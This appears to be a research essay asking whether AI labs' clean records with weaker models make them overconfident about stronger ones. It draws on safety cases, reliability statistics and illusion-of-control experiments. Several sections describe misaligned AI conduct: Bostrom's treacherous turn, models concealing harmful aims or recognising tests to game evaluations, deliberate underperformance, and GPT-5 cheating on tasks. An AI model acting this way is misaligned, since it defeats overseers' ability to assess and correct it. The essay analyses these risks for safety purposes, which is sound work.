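# Whether early success with weaker models makes AI labs worse judges of risk

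## The question and what a safety case is

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most capable AI models have released several generations of them since the early 2020s, each able to do more than the last. Before each release, staff had to judge whether the new model was safe enough to use and sell. They now make that judgement knowing that they approved the earlier models, millions of people used them, and no catastrophe followed.

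Suppose a lab has released five generations of models this way with good outcomes, and its sixth is far stronger, able for example to break into well-defended computer networks or do most of the lab's own research. The five good outcomes are some evidence about the sixth model. Staff have learned which safeguards work in practice, and if the sixth model was built with much the same methods as the fifth, it probably behaves similarly in many ways. But a weak model with a serious flaw may do little damage simply because it is weak, so good outcomes with weak models don't establish how a strong one would behave.

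People who have now been right five times may, for psychological and organizational reasons, give that history a different weight than it deserves as evidence. The worry is that success with weaker models makes a lab overconfident and therefore a worse judge of the next model. No study has tested this inside an AI lab, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from statistics, laboratory experiments, studies of firms and forecasters, accident inquiries, and the AI labs' own documents.

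### How a lab judges a model

The large labs follow similar published procedures, which start with a list of ways a model could do great harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, the automation of AI research, and models that undermine human control. For each danger, Google sets a level of capability at which a model without safeguards might cause severe harm. Staff then run capability tests, in which they give the model tasks from the harmful scenario, along with tools and extra computing power, and see how close it comes to that level. If the model stays below every level, Google treats the risk as acceptable on that ground alone, because a model that lacks the ability cannot contribute much to the harm, whatever its inclinations.

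A model's inclinations need separate tests for misalignment, which means acting on aims or dispositions that its developers did not intend and would reject. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff look for such dispositions by studying the model's behaviour, examining its internal workings, and red-teaming it (deliberately trying to provoke bad conduct). Anthropic concedes that all these methods face a difficulty, because models may become increasingly able to detect that they are being tested and to manipulate the results.

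OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three kinds of safeguards: monitoring that catches bad behaviour, training that makes it rarer, and security measures that limit what a model can reach. These safeguards take substantial resources, and OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

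Someone has to combine these pieces into a judgement about the remaining risk. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report, a written argument about how much risk the company's current models pose and why. Colleagues criticize it, and the chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision. In some circumstances outside reviewers must also examine the report, and they may publish their disagreement, but they have no veto. At OpenAI, according to its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. So much depends on the confidence of a fairly small number of people inside the company, who are often the same people who approved the earlier models.

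Google's procedure also formally allows staff to consider the "historical incidence and severity of related events" when they weigh the remaining risk of misuse. If the data suggest that attempts at misuse are unlikely, the safeguards need not be as strong. This is reasonable up to a point, and Google's example concerns models that have already reached the capability level in question. But the first model to reach a level has no such predecessors, so staff must either use data from weaker models or other companies' models, or assess the risk without historical data.

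### Safety cases

The written argument that joins tests and safeguards is called a safety case, and engineers in other industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an argument, laid out in steps and backed by evidence, for why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It starts with a main claim about outcomes. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones and explains why they add up to it, and evidence supports each smaller claim. Buhl, Sett and colleagues also require a statement of scope, which gives the conditions under which the argument holds.

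In their sketch for an AI model, the top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk. A risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. The argument, which is one from inability, is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it falls short on each of the dangerous abilities the event would require. The developer's evidence is test results, reports from outside red-teamers and a forecast of how far users might improve the model after release. The scope includes a margin for such improvement, and the developer must write a new case once the model exceeds it.

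Readers of a safety case are supposed to assume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. A developer who points out that nothing has gone wrong so far must therefore explain why that fact is relevant to this system in this setting. A few years without an incident could never confirm a risk as low as one in ten million, so the argument depends almost entirely on that explanation.

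Safety cases began in the nuclear industry. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, a fire at the Windscale plutonium works in 1957 led Britain to pass its first Nuclear Installations Act. The industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces their later spread, much of it in response to disasters. Chemical plants came under similar rules after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and the Seveso accident occurred in Italy two years later. Offshore oil followed after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Aviation and defence also adopted the method. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one standard graphical notation, according to figures cited in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

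Wilkinson, who worked as an offshore safety official in Australia, thinks the main benefit of a safety case comes from preparing it. While writing theirs, the owners of one oil platform from the 1970s found that long stretches of pressure-relief pipe had no emergency shutdown valves. Operating the platform had not revealed this gap, which they spent about £6 million fixing. Wilkinson also insists that the operator must write the case knowing that a competent, independent regulator will attack it and can forbid the activity. The AI labs' procedures do not meet this condition, because the company that writes the argument also decides whether to accept it.

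The method can also go badly wrong. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, looks back on an inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft and its 14 crew. The safety cases that the inquiry examined tended to start from a prior assumption of safety. Their writers set out to show that an aircraft was safe and did not ask what might make it unsafe, so that the documents became "self-fulfilling prophesies". Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable, but proposed renaming them "risk cases" to shift their writers' attention. (Anthropic's staff gave a related reason for the title "risk report": Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, wanted to describe the existing level of risk without implying that they had achieved a level fixed in advance.)

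Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for a weakness closely related to the present question. They point out that engineers trust an aircraft because of decisions made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. AI safety cases rest much more on the developer having looked for problems at the time of release and found none. A lab's good record could slip into such an argument, because earlier models in which nobody found problems look like more of the same evidence. The comparison with aircraft is somewhat unfair to the labs, since nobody designs a language model's dispositions part by part as one designs a wing, and Buhl and colleagues admit that no one yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. But if labs can't make the design argument, they should be less confident,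 and should not treat a run of good outcomes as a substitute for it.

### Overconfidence and calibration

Overconfidence is confidence above what the evidence warrants. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three forms of it, using the example of a ten-question quiz. A student who believes she got five answers right, but got three, overestimates her performance. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high, as when a student thinks she came top of the class but half the class did better. Overprecision is being too sure of one's estimates. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains, say, the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. *Overconfidence in probability distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues) found that people are aware of the gaps in their knowledge but do not know how to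 account for them in their estimates.

A lab might overestimate how well its safeguards work, or believe without good reason that it is more cautious than its competitors. It might also have the right best guess about a model's risk but put far too narrow a range around it, which is perhaps the most dangerous error when the harm lies at the edge of the range.

High confidence can be justified if it is calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 99 per cent chance to each of a thousand events and about 990 of them happen, the forecaster is both very confident and well calibrated. A lab may likewise be right to be nearly certain that its next model will do no great harm.

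One wrong forecast also does not prove a bias. Suppose a lab puts the chance of a serious incident at 2 per cent and an incident happens. A calibrated forecaster will see this happen, on average, once in every fifty such forecasts. Suppose also that an observer had thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the lab was overconfident and the true risk was 10 per cent. The incident is five times as probable if the observer's suspicion is correct, so it should raise that suspicion to about 56 per cent, which is still well short of proof. Had there been no incident, the suspicion would have fallen only to about 19 per cent, so a good outcome does little to distinguish a calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one.

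Moore and Healy add the complication that people can misjudge their performance in either direction. People finish a task with only a rough impression of how they did, so they sensibly estimate a score between that impression and what they had expected beforehand. They therefore tend to underestimate their scores after an easy quiz, though they also tend to think they beat everyone else, and to overestimate their scores after a hard one. For example, a student who has learned from easy quizzes to expect nine out of ten may score five on a hard one, have only a vague sense of having got about five, and guess seven.

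If keeping weak models safe was easy and keeping strong ones safe is hard, a lab could make the same error without being vain or careless, just by averaging in expectations it formed on the easier task. One could fairly fault the lab for failing to notice that the task had changed.

### Bostrom's scenario of 2014

The worry predates the current labs' track records. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a story that also circulates separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In the story, AI systems come to drive cars and trains and to control military robots. Accidents lead some people to call for regulation and others to predict ruin. But the accidents become rarer as the systems get smarter, and the public concludes from solid data that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is."

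A group of researchers then builds a more general system and tests it in isolation. It behaves well, and its behavior improves as they make it more intelligent. By then, anyone who objects looks foolish. Alarmists have been wrong for years, the trend contradicts them, and large industries and scientific careers depend on going ahead. The researchers release the system, and it acts against them.

Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn" and describes more than one way it could happen. The system may have behaved well as a strategy, waiting until it was strong enough to act on other aims. But it may also have behaved well without any deception, and its years of good behaviour would still be no guide to what it does later. For example, a system with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy will do useful work as long as that is the best available means, but will change course once it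 is clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more thoroughly.

The story shows how such a thing could happen, but gives no reason to think it likely. Until the turn, a safe system and a treacherous one behave alike, but if we discounted all good behaviour for that reason, we could never learn anything favourable about any system by watching it. To use the argument against a particular model, we need some reason to expect the turn to come with that model, such as a new ability that gives it options earlier models lacked.

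People at a lab can misjudge risk without being overconfident in the psychologists' sense. They may read their data carefully and still be wrong, because the data come from a different kind of system from the one they are judging. So evidence that a lab's record misled them does not show that success made them overconfident.

### The four links

The claim that success makes labs worse judges of risk needs more than that, because it has four linked steps and each needs its own evidence.

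The first link is that success raises confidence. Evidence that people or firms become more confident after doing well would support it. The strongest support would come from cases where chance decided who did well, because otherwise confident people and firms may simply succeed more often. Evidence that confidence stays the same after success, or that people become more cautious after coming through a risk safely, would count against the link.

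Next, confidence has to rise more than it should. Some increase is justified, since success is often a sign of skill. Evidence that confidence rises after mere luck, or that forecasts become less well calibrated after a run of good results, would support the link. The link would fail if accuracy improved in step with confidence. Moore and Healy's results on easy tasks are a reason not to assume the answer in advance.

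The excess confidence must then affect the safety argument. Overconfident staff might still write a careful document because a procedure requires new tests or a reviewer removes weak passages. Two signs would suggest that overconfidence had affected the argument: the document relies on older models' good behavior without explaining why the new model is similar, or staff cut back on tests because earlier models had always passed. It would be a sign against this if the lab treated its history as minor support, or stopped when it lacked evidence about the current model. OpenAI did the latter in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until smaller runs had provided more evidence of alignment, although it did so after a security incident rather than a period without problems.

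Last, labs have to become worse at judging the risk of stronger models as a result. This is the hardest link to test, because there are few labs, few model generations and few serious failures. The best support would be a series of forecasts that underestimated risk, and did so by more when the lab had relied more heavily on its record. Forecasts that stayed accurate as models grew stronger would count against it, as would forecasts that overestimated risk as often as they underestimated it.

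## What a clean record can show about a stronger system

To tell whether success has made a lab overconfident, we need to know how much confidence its record justifies. Reliability engineers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly for aircraft, power stations and, more recently, self-driving cars. They usually start with the easiest case, where the system never changes and someone notices every failure. Even then, a failure-free record (a period of operation with no observed serious failures) supports only modest claims.

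### The rule of three

Suppose people use a system n times, and each use has the same unknown probability p of ending in a serious failure. Suppose also that the uses are independent, so one failure doesn't change the chance of another. The chance that all n uses go well is then (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean record would be very unlikely, so observing one lets us rule out large values of p. Statisticians conventionally rule out the values that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time.

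The largest failure rate p that we cannot rule out is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, known as the rule of three, means that after n trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

After 3,000 clean uses, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one failure in a thousand uses. The true rate may be much lower, but the record can't establish that. A system that fails on average once in 2,000 uses would still have more than a one-in-five chance of getting through 3,000 uses without a failure.

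The upper bound depends on what counts as a trial. If a lab's models have taken part in a billion conversations and none led to a catastrophe, the rule gives an upper bound of three catastrophes per billion conversations. But if the worry is that a whole generation of models might have a dangerous disposition, the conversations with one generation are not independent, and the lab has only as many trials as it has had generations. The lab imagined earlier had five, which is too few for the 3/n shortcut, but the exact equation gives an upper bound of 45 per cent per generation.

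Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result with a different argument. They ask how far to trust a new product when the method that produced it has always succeeded. Someone who initially knows nothing about the method's chance of success, and then sees it succeed in all n attempts, should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, this probability is 6/7, so the chance of failure is still one in seven. Hardly anyone knows this little about an AI model before its release, since capability tests and much other evidence are available. The figure shows only how little assurance the five successes provide by themselves.

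### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Safety standards often require failure rates far below one in a thousand. Civil aviation, for example, requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive. But they show that if a program has run for t hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, it has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. We would therefore have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of a billion more.

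Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, made the same point in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testing would take. Their example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

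Fixing each fault as it appears can still take far too long to reach the target. Butler and Finelli estimated the time needed for an experimental program whose failures became rarer as programmers removed its bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. It takes this long because common faults appear early and rare ones late. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

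The best-known calculation of this kind concerns self-driving cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they do no worse. This is the rule of three with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the bound. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the cars' actual death rate to within 20 per cent, if it were about the same as the human one, they would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

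A clean record also can't show that a risk is below the threshold in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, one in ten million per year, because the rule of three would require 30 million clean years. Anyone who believes a risk is this low must believe it mainly for other reasons. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but who will test it for only a thousand. The assessor must nearly believe this before the test begins.

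### When the model changes

These calculations all assume that the system we want to predict is the one we watched. A lab that releases a new model is in a different position. Suppose that it takes 0.001 as the old model's failure rate, after 3,000 clean uses. Its engineers think there is a 90 per cent chance that the new model will fail at the same rate. They give a 10 per cent chance to something important having changed, in which case the new model will fail at a rate of 0.05, or once in twenty uses. The expected risk per use is then

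0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0009 + 0.005 = 0.0059.

About 85 per cent of this comes from the possibility that the new model is different. More experience with the old model hardly helps. Another 3,000 clean uses would halve the old model's bound, but the expected risk of the new one would fall only from 0.0059 to 0.00545, and even an endless clean record would leave it at 0.005. Fifty clean uses of the new model would do far more. A model that fails once in twenty uses would very probably have failed by then, so the expected risk would drop to about 0.0014. (The fifty uses must resemble the ones that matter, which is hard to arrange if the danger lies in rare situations.)

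Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply the same formula to newly approved systems such as aircraft. Suppose a manufacturer claims that the chance of an accident is at most one in a billion per flight. If we are 99 per cent sure of the claim, and think the chance could be one in a thousand if the claim is wrong, the risk on the next flight could be as high as one in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed figure. Proving an even lower figure with the same 99 per cent confidence would barely reduce the risk, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument.

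A second line of argument would help. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, recommends "backup claims", which limit how bad things can be if the main claim is false. If the lab in the example could show that its security measures would hold the failure rate to 0.01 even if the model had changed in an important way, the expected risk would fall from 0.0059 to 0.0019.

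The problem with the calculation is the 10 per cent figure, which nobody knows how to measure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They ask how similar building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry out the pilot's commands. A mechanical engineer can test a part under more stress than it will meet in service and infer that it will cope with less. This inference is much weaker for software, which often fails on particular combinations of inputs and has no single quantity that corresponds to stress.

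A lab therefore has to estimate the chance of an important change by judgement, and overconfidence could badly distort that estimate. If a run of successes led the engineers to lower it from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, their estimate of the risk would fall from 0.0059 to about 0.0015, although they had learned nothing new about the model.

AI models also change quickly. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a roughly tenfold increase each year. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that METR's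 doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent under different assumptions, though the horizons themselves were much less certain. An error of 10 per cent in the 3.6 months would put the yearly increase between eightfold and thirteenfold.

So a lab that cites a clean year is combining the records of models that differ about tenfold in the length of task they can do. A model with a longer time horizon is more capable, but not necessarily more dangerous. Even if only the length of the tasks changed, though, the old record would be weaker evidence of safety. Suppose the 3,000 clean uses lasted an hour each and the chance of failure depends only on how many hours the model works. Those 3,000 hours are equivalent to 300 ten-hour tasks, so the upper bound on the chance of failure is one in a hundred for a ten-hour task, compared with one in a thousand for a one-hour task. A failure that takes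 a model several hours to cause also could not have happened in any of the one-hour tasks.

### When failures go unseen

A lab's record contains only the failures someone noticed. If the lab detects a tenth of its failures, 3,000 uses without a detected failure show that detected failures occur less than once in a thousand uses. The rate of all failures could be ten times as high, so the upper bound rises from 3/n to 30/n, where n is the number of uses. For 3,000 uses, that is one in a hundred. The lab would need 30,000 clean uses to bring the bound back to one in a thousand.

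Many failures go unreported even when they cause physical damage. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles of human driving in the United States, but estimate the total at 382. Some failures of an AI model would be much harder to see than a crash, such as a subtle security flaw in a long program it wrote, or a wrong result in research that nobody repeats.

A lab with poor monitoring will tend to have a cleaner record than an equally safe lab with good monitoring. Before we give a record any weight, we need to estimate the share of failures the lab would have caught. A lab could do this by planting known failures and counting how many its staff and automated monitors find, although planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones. It would have to repeat the test for each new model. If the share detected fell from a half to a tenth as the models' work became harder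 to check, the upper bound on the failure rate supported by the same clean record would be five times higher.

### When a model hides its aims

The failures discussed so far are accidents, which happen whether or not anyone is watching. In Bostrom's scenario, a system with harmful aims behaves well because its makers are watching, so a clean record under observation doesn't show that the system is safe.

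Imagine a thousand models, of which 100 have hidden harmful aims. Before we look at any model's record, the probability that it is harmful is 10 per cent, which is called the prior probability. The lab watches and tests all of them, and we assume for simplicity that it never raises a false alarm. If the lab cannot detect hidden aims, all thousand models end up with clean records, and the probability stays at 10 per cent. If it catches half of the harmful models, 50 remain among the 950 with clean records, or about 5 per cent. If it catches nine in ten, 10 remain among 910, or about 1 per cent.

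This calculation does not include the number of conversations. A model that can conceal its aims through a thousand conversations may be able to do so through a million, and if it can, we learn nothing from the other 999,000. The evidence has to come from checks that such a model would probably fail.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes one attempt at a check of this kind. METR used AI to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 for signs that the model was deliberately performing below its ability, and concluded that this was unlikely. The review also found many cases in which the model had cheated on tasks, which is some evidence that the review could detect misconduct. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. But METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take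 considerable work.

If a stronger model is better at recognising tests, as Anthropic fears, the lab's chance of catching a concealed aim might fall from nine in ten to one in two. A clean result would then leave a 5 per cent probability that the model has a concealed aim, up from 1 per cent. Staff who have seen several generations pass the same checks could easily miss this change, because a pass looks the same each time.

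### What earlier models do tell us

Earlier models can still be good evidence about a new one that the lab built in much the same way. In the example with 0.0059, that similarity would be a sensible reason to give the new model a 90 per cent chance of failing as rarely as the old one. If the engineers knew of no earlier model and thought the two failure rates, 0.001 and 0.05, equally likely, the expected risk would be 0.0255. Knowing that a similar model has worked well cuts this to 0.0059, less than a quarter as much.

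Research on self-driving cars suggests that an old record can add confidence, but only up to a limit. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle that moves to a new setting with somewhat fewer difficult situations. The calculation starts from 80 per cent confidence in the vehicle and 90 per cent confidence that the new setting is no worse than the old. After 200 clean trials in the new setting alone, a cautious assessor could be 84.4 per cent confident. Adding 1,000 clean trials from the old setting raises this to about 89.9 per cent. Any number of further trials there would add little, because the limit depends on what the assessor believed at the start, including how well the two settings match.

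Teams also learn by doing. Aviation authorities require airlines to report serious incidents as well as accidents, so that engineers can find and fix the causes, and accident rates have fallen for decades. AI labs presumably learn in a similar way, and some of that knowledge will carry over to the next model even if the current model's dispositions do not. But Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where a new fix is as likely to make them worse as better.

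A lab that has learned this way can usually say what went wrong, what it changed and how it knows the change worked. That is a much stronger argument than the fact that nothing terrible happened. So a lab probably learns more from a period with many small problems, all of which it noticed, than from one in which it noticed none.

### Confidence in stages

Some engineers have looked for a careful way to let a system's good record justify its wider use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that aviation regulators cannot obtain enough evidence about the whole lifetime of a new type of aircraft before they certify it. They need enough confidence only for, say, the first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying. If those months go well, the added experience supports another six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

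Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn this practice into mathematics. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and an assessor who fills in all those numbers will be inventing many of them. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor supplies only the part of the prior that he or she can defend. The method then considers every complete prior that fits that part and reports the least favourable answer. (Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, have since extended the mathematics.)

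In the simplest version, the assessor gives only the probability that the system has no dangerous fault and so would never fail. Suppose this is 92 per cent. The other 8 per cent covers faults that could cause failures at any rate. A fault that causes frequent failures would almost certainly have shown up already, and one that causes them extremely rarely will probably not matter soon. The worst case is a fault that causes failures rarely enough to have stayed hidden so far but often enough to appear before long. Even if the whole 8 per cent belongs to faults like this, a clean record gives 95 per cent confidence that no failure will occur over a future period five times as long as the record.

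An assessor needs a prior of only 82 per cent to reach the same 95 per cent confidence about a future period as long as the record. The assessor needs a prior of about 95 per cent for a period a hundred times as long, so the record adds almost nothing. A record is therefore most useful for deciding what to do next, and does little to support claims about the distant future.

"Five times as long" refers to the amount of use, so it covers less time when use is growing. If vehicles join a fleet at a steady rate, a clean first year supports about another year and a half of operation rather than five. If use doubled every year, a clean record would support a little over two and a half more years, however long the record was.

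A strong prior can greatly reduce the testing needed. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million miles without a death would be enough, instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, if we were already 90 per cent confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target. That confidence needs evidence, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest looking at the fraction of similar systems that turned out to be free of dangerous faults after similar checks. A lab could properly use its earlier models in this way, but five models would not support a figure like 92 per cent. Good engineering practice does not guarantee the absence of such faults either. NASA spent heavily on the early Space Shuttle software, yet it had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

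The method requires the probability of failure to stay the same, so neither the system nor its use may change unless someone can convincingly show that the change does not make the system less safe. Past uses must also be representative of future ones. A car's record from summer driving, for instance, provides little evidence about its safety in winter. A single failure destroys the confidence built up so far, because it proves that the system has a fault.

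Bishop and colleagues think that simple vehicles in controlled places, such as mines or factories, could meet these conditions. They are much more doubtful about self-driving cars on public roads, which depend on machine learning, receive frequent updates and meet situations that nobody planned for. For those cars, they would rely on the method only for a short early period or between updates.

A large AI model is more like the car on the public road than the vehicle in the mine. Still, a lab could reasonably use the method to decide whether to give more people access to a model that it has already released and not altered. It could not apply that model's record to a stronger one without first showing that the new model is at least as safe, which is what the record was meant to help show. The safer course would be to start a new record, giving the stronger model few users and permissions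 at first and adding more as its record grew. But a model that was waiting for wider access before it acted on harmful aims would pass every early stage, so the lab would also need checks that could detect such a model.

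## Experiments on the illusion of control and early success

A record without failures justifies some confidence in the next system, though often not much. To test whether success makes people more confident than it should, psychologists began with games of pure chance, where the correct level of confidence is known. Someone who has just called ten coin tosses correctly still has a 50 per cent chance of calling the next one.

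### Lottery tickets and coin tosses

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer named the "illusion of control", the belief that one has more influence over an outcome than one really has. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe Langer's best-known experiment, in which office workers paid a dollar each for lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven workers picked their own card, and the experimenter handed each of another 26 a card matched to one that somebody had picked. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Workers who had picked their card wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

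In another of Langer's experiments, some people learned the three numbers on their lottery ticket over successive days and others learned them all at once. The experimenter then offered to swap the ticket for one in a different lottery with clearly better odds. Sixty-four per cent of those who had learned their numbers over successive days kept the worse ticket, compared with 32 per cent of those who had learned them all at once.

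Nobody in these experiments had yet won anything, so they are weak evidence about the effects of success. Langer and Roth studied success directly in "Heads I win, tails it's chance", published the same year. *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (Eben, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Participants called 30 coin tosses, and the experimenters had secretly arranged the results so that everyone was right exactly 15 times. One group won seven of the first eight tosses and then lost more and more often. A second group had the same sequence in reverse, and a third had wins scattered throughout. Afterwards, the early winners rated themselves better at predicting tosses than the other groups did. They also remembered making more correct calls and expected to make more in the next 100 tosses.

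The paper's title suggests an explanation. A player who wins early starts to suspect they have some skill and blames later losses on bad luck. A player who loses early decides that the game is random and still thinks so after later wins. A lab would make the early winner's mistake if it treated its first good releases as proof of its methods and a later incident as a fluke.

The experiment is a good test of the first link, that success raises confidence, because the experimenters decided who won early, which rules out confidence as the cause of the success. But all three groups won equally often, so the experiment tests the timing of success and not the amount. It can't be used to estimate how much more confident a lab would be after five good releases than after two.

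Langer thought that people confuse chance with skill when a game of chance has features that normally go with skill, such as choice or competition. In 1998 the psychologist Suzanne Thompson and colleagues proposed a more general account, the "control heuristic", in which people judge their control over an outcome by whether they intended it and whether they can see a connection between it and something they did. This usually works well. Someone who wants light, presses a switch and sees the lamp come on is right to feel in control. But the heuristic leads people to overestimate their control when the outcome would have happened anyway, and to underestimate it when they have influence but cannot see how their actions produce the result.

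Staff at an AI lab want a model to behave well, they train it to, and it does. By this rule, they would feel in control even if only the model's weakness had kept it from doing harm.

### How well the findings have held up

Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber ran four experiments in 1995 to replicate Langer's lottery result and a related finding. All four failed, according to a passage quoted in *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015).

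Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) posed a much larger challenge, with 17 experiments on 10,825 people. In the first seven, participants either chose their numbers or colours in a lottery or received them at random. Choosers were no more confident of winning and, in the experiments that allowed betting, no more willing to bet. To check that their measures could detect a real difference, Klusowski and colleagues also ran two versions of a lottery. When all six numbers had the same chance of winning, people who chose a number bet 18 cents on average, the same as people who did not. When the chances differed, so that choosing was useful, choosers bet 25 cents and the others 20.

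An apparent illusion of control did appear when people estimated the probability that their box, out of three identical ones, held a dollar. In one experiment, people who chose their box gave it a 35.6 per cent chance on average, and people who were assigned one gave it 32.1 per cent. But about three-quarters of the participants gave their box the correct one-in-three chance. The difference came from a minority who thought some boxes were more likely to win than others. They picked a favoured box when they could, and often got a different one when the computer assigned it. In the last two experiments, some people gave their probabilities before anyone had a box, and their answers showed that people's choices only reflected beliefs they already held.

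Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. About 21 per cent rated the boxes' chances as unequal before receiving one, and about 22 per cent did so afterwards, whether or not they had chosen their box. Clark and Wohl accept that choosing alone changes very little, but reply that choice is only one of many things that can strengthen a feeling that a game involves more than chance.

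That is a fair defence of Langer, but the distinction between causing a belief and reflecting one matters for labs too. Staff who trust their safeguards more than outsiders do may have chosen those safeguards because they already trusted them. People who think the risks are manageable may also be more likely to join a lab. So a gap in confidence between staff and outside critics would not show that a run of successes had made the staff overconfident.

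The coin-toss result has replicated better, although with a smaller effect. Eben and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis that found a large effect of the order of wins, 0.89 standard deviations, but it covered only four studies with a total of 312 people. When they repeated the game online with 289 people, early winners scored 0.40 standard deviations higher than late winners on the five questions combined. Early winners remembered about one and a half more correct calls out of 30 and expected about six more in the next 100.

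In a second paper, Eben and colleagues (2022) ran two larger experiments with about 600 people each, and the difference fell to 0.31. In one of them, everyone then called another 24 tosses, with the wins in random order, and answered the questions again. This time the difference was only 0.03. On average, people estimated their ability at close to chance or a little below it, even if they had won early. Winning early had made them less pessimistic than the others, but not overconfident. These results give some support to the first link but hardly any to the second, that confidence rises by more than it should.

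Few others have tried to replicate the study. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only these two papers, one as successful and the other as mixed.

Studies disagree on whether early or late wins raise confidence more. Ejova, Navarro and Delfabbro (2013), in *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*, had 334 people bet on free kicks in a computer soccer game that worked like a slot machine. Everyone won 8 of 48 rounds, whatever they did. Those whose wins came late gave more credit to their own skill and strategy than those whose wins came early. Ejova and colleagues suggest that a rising rate of success feels like learning, while a falling rate makes people think their strategy doesn't work. Of five earlier experiments, four had found a stronger effect from early wins and one from late wins.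 Ejova and colleagues also object that Langer and Roth mostly asked people how many predictions they had got right or would get right, and that the answers may depend more on memory than on belief in control.

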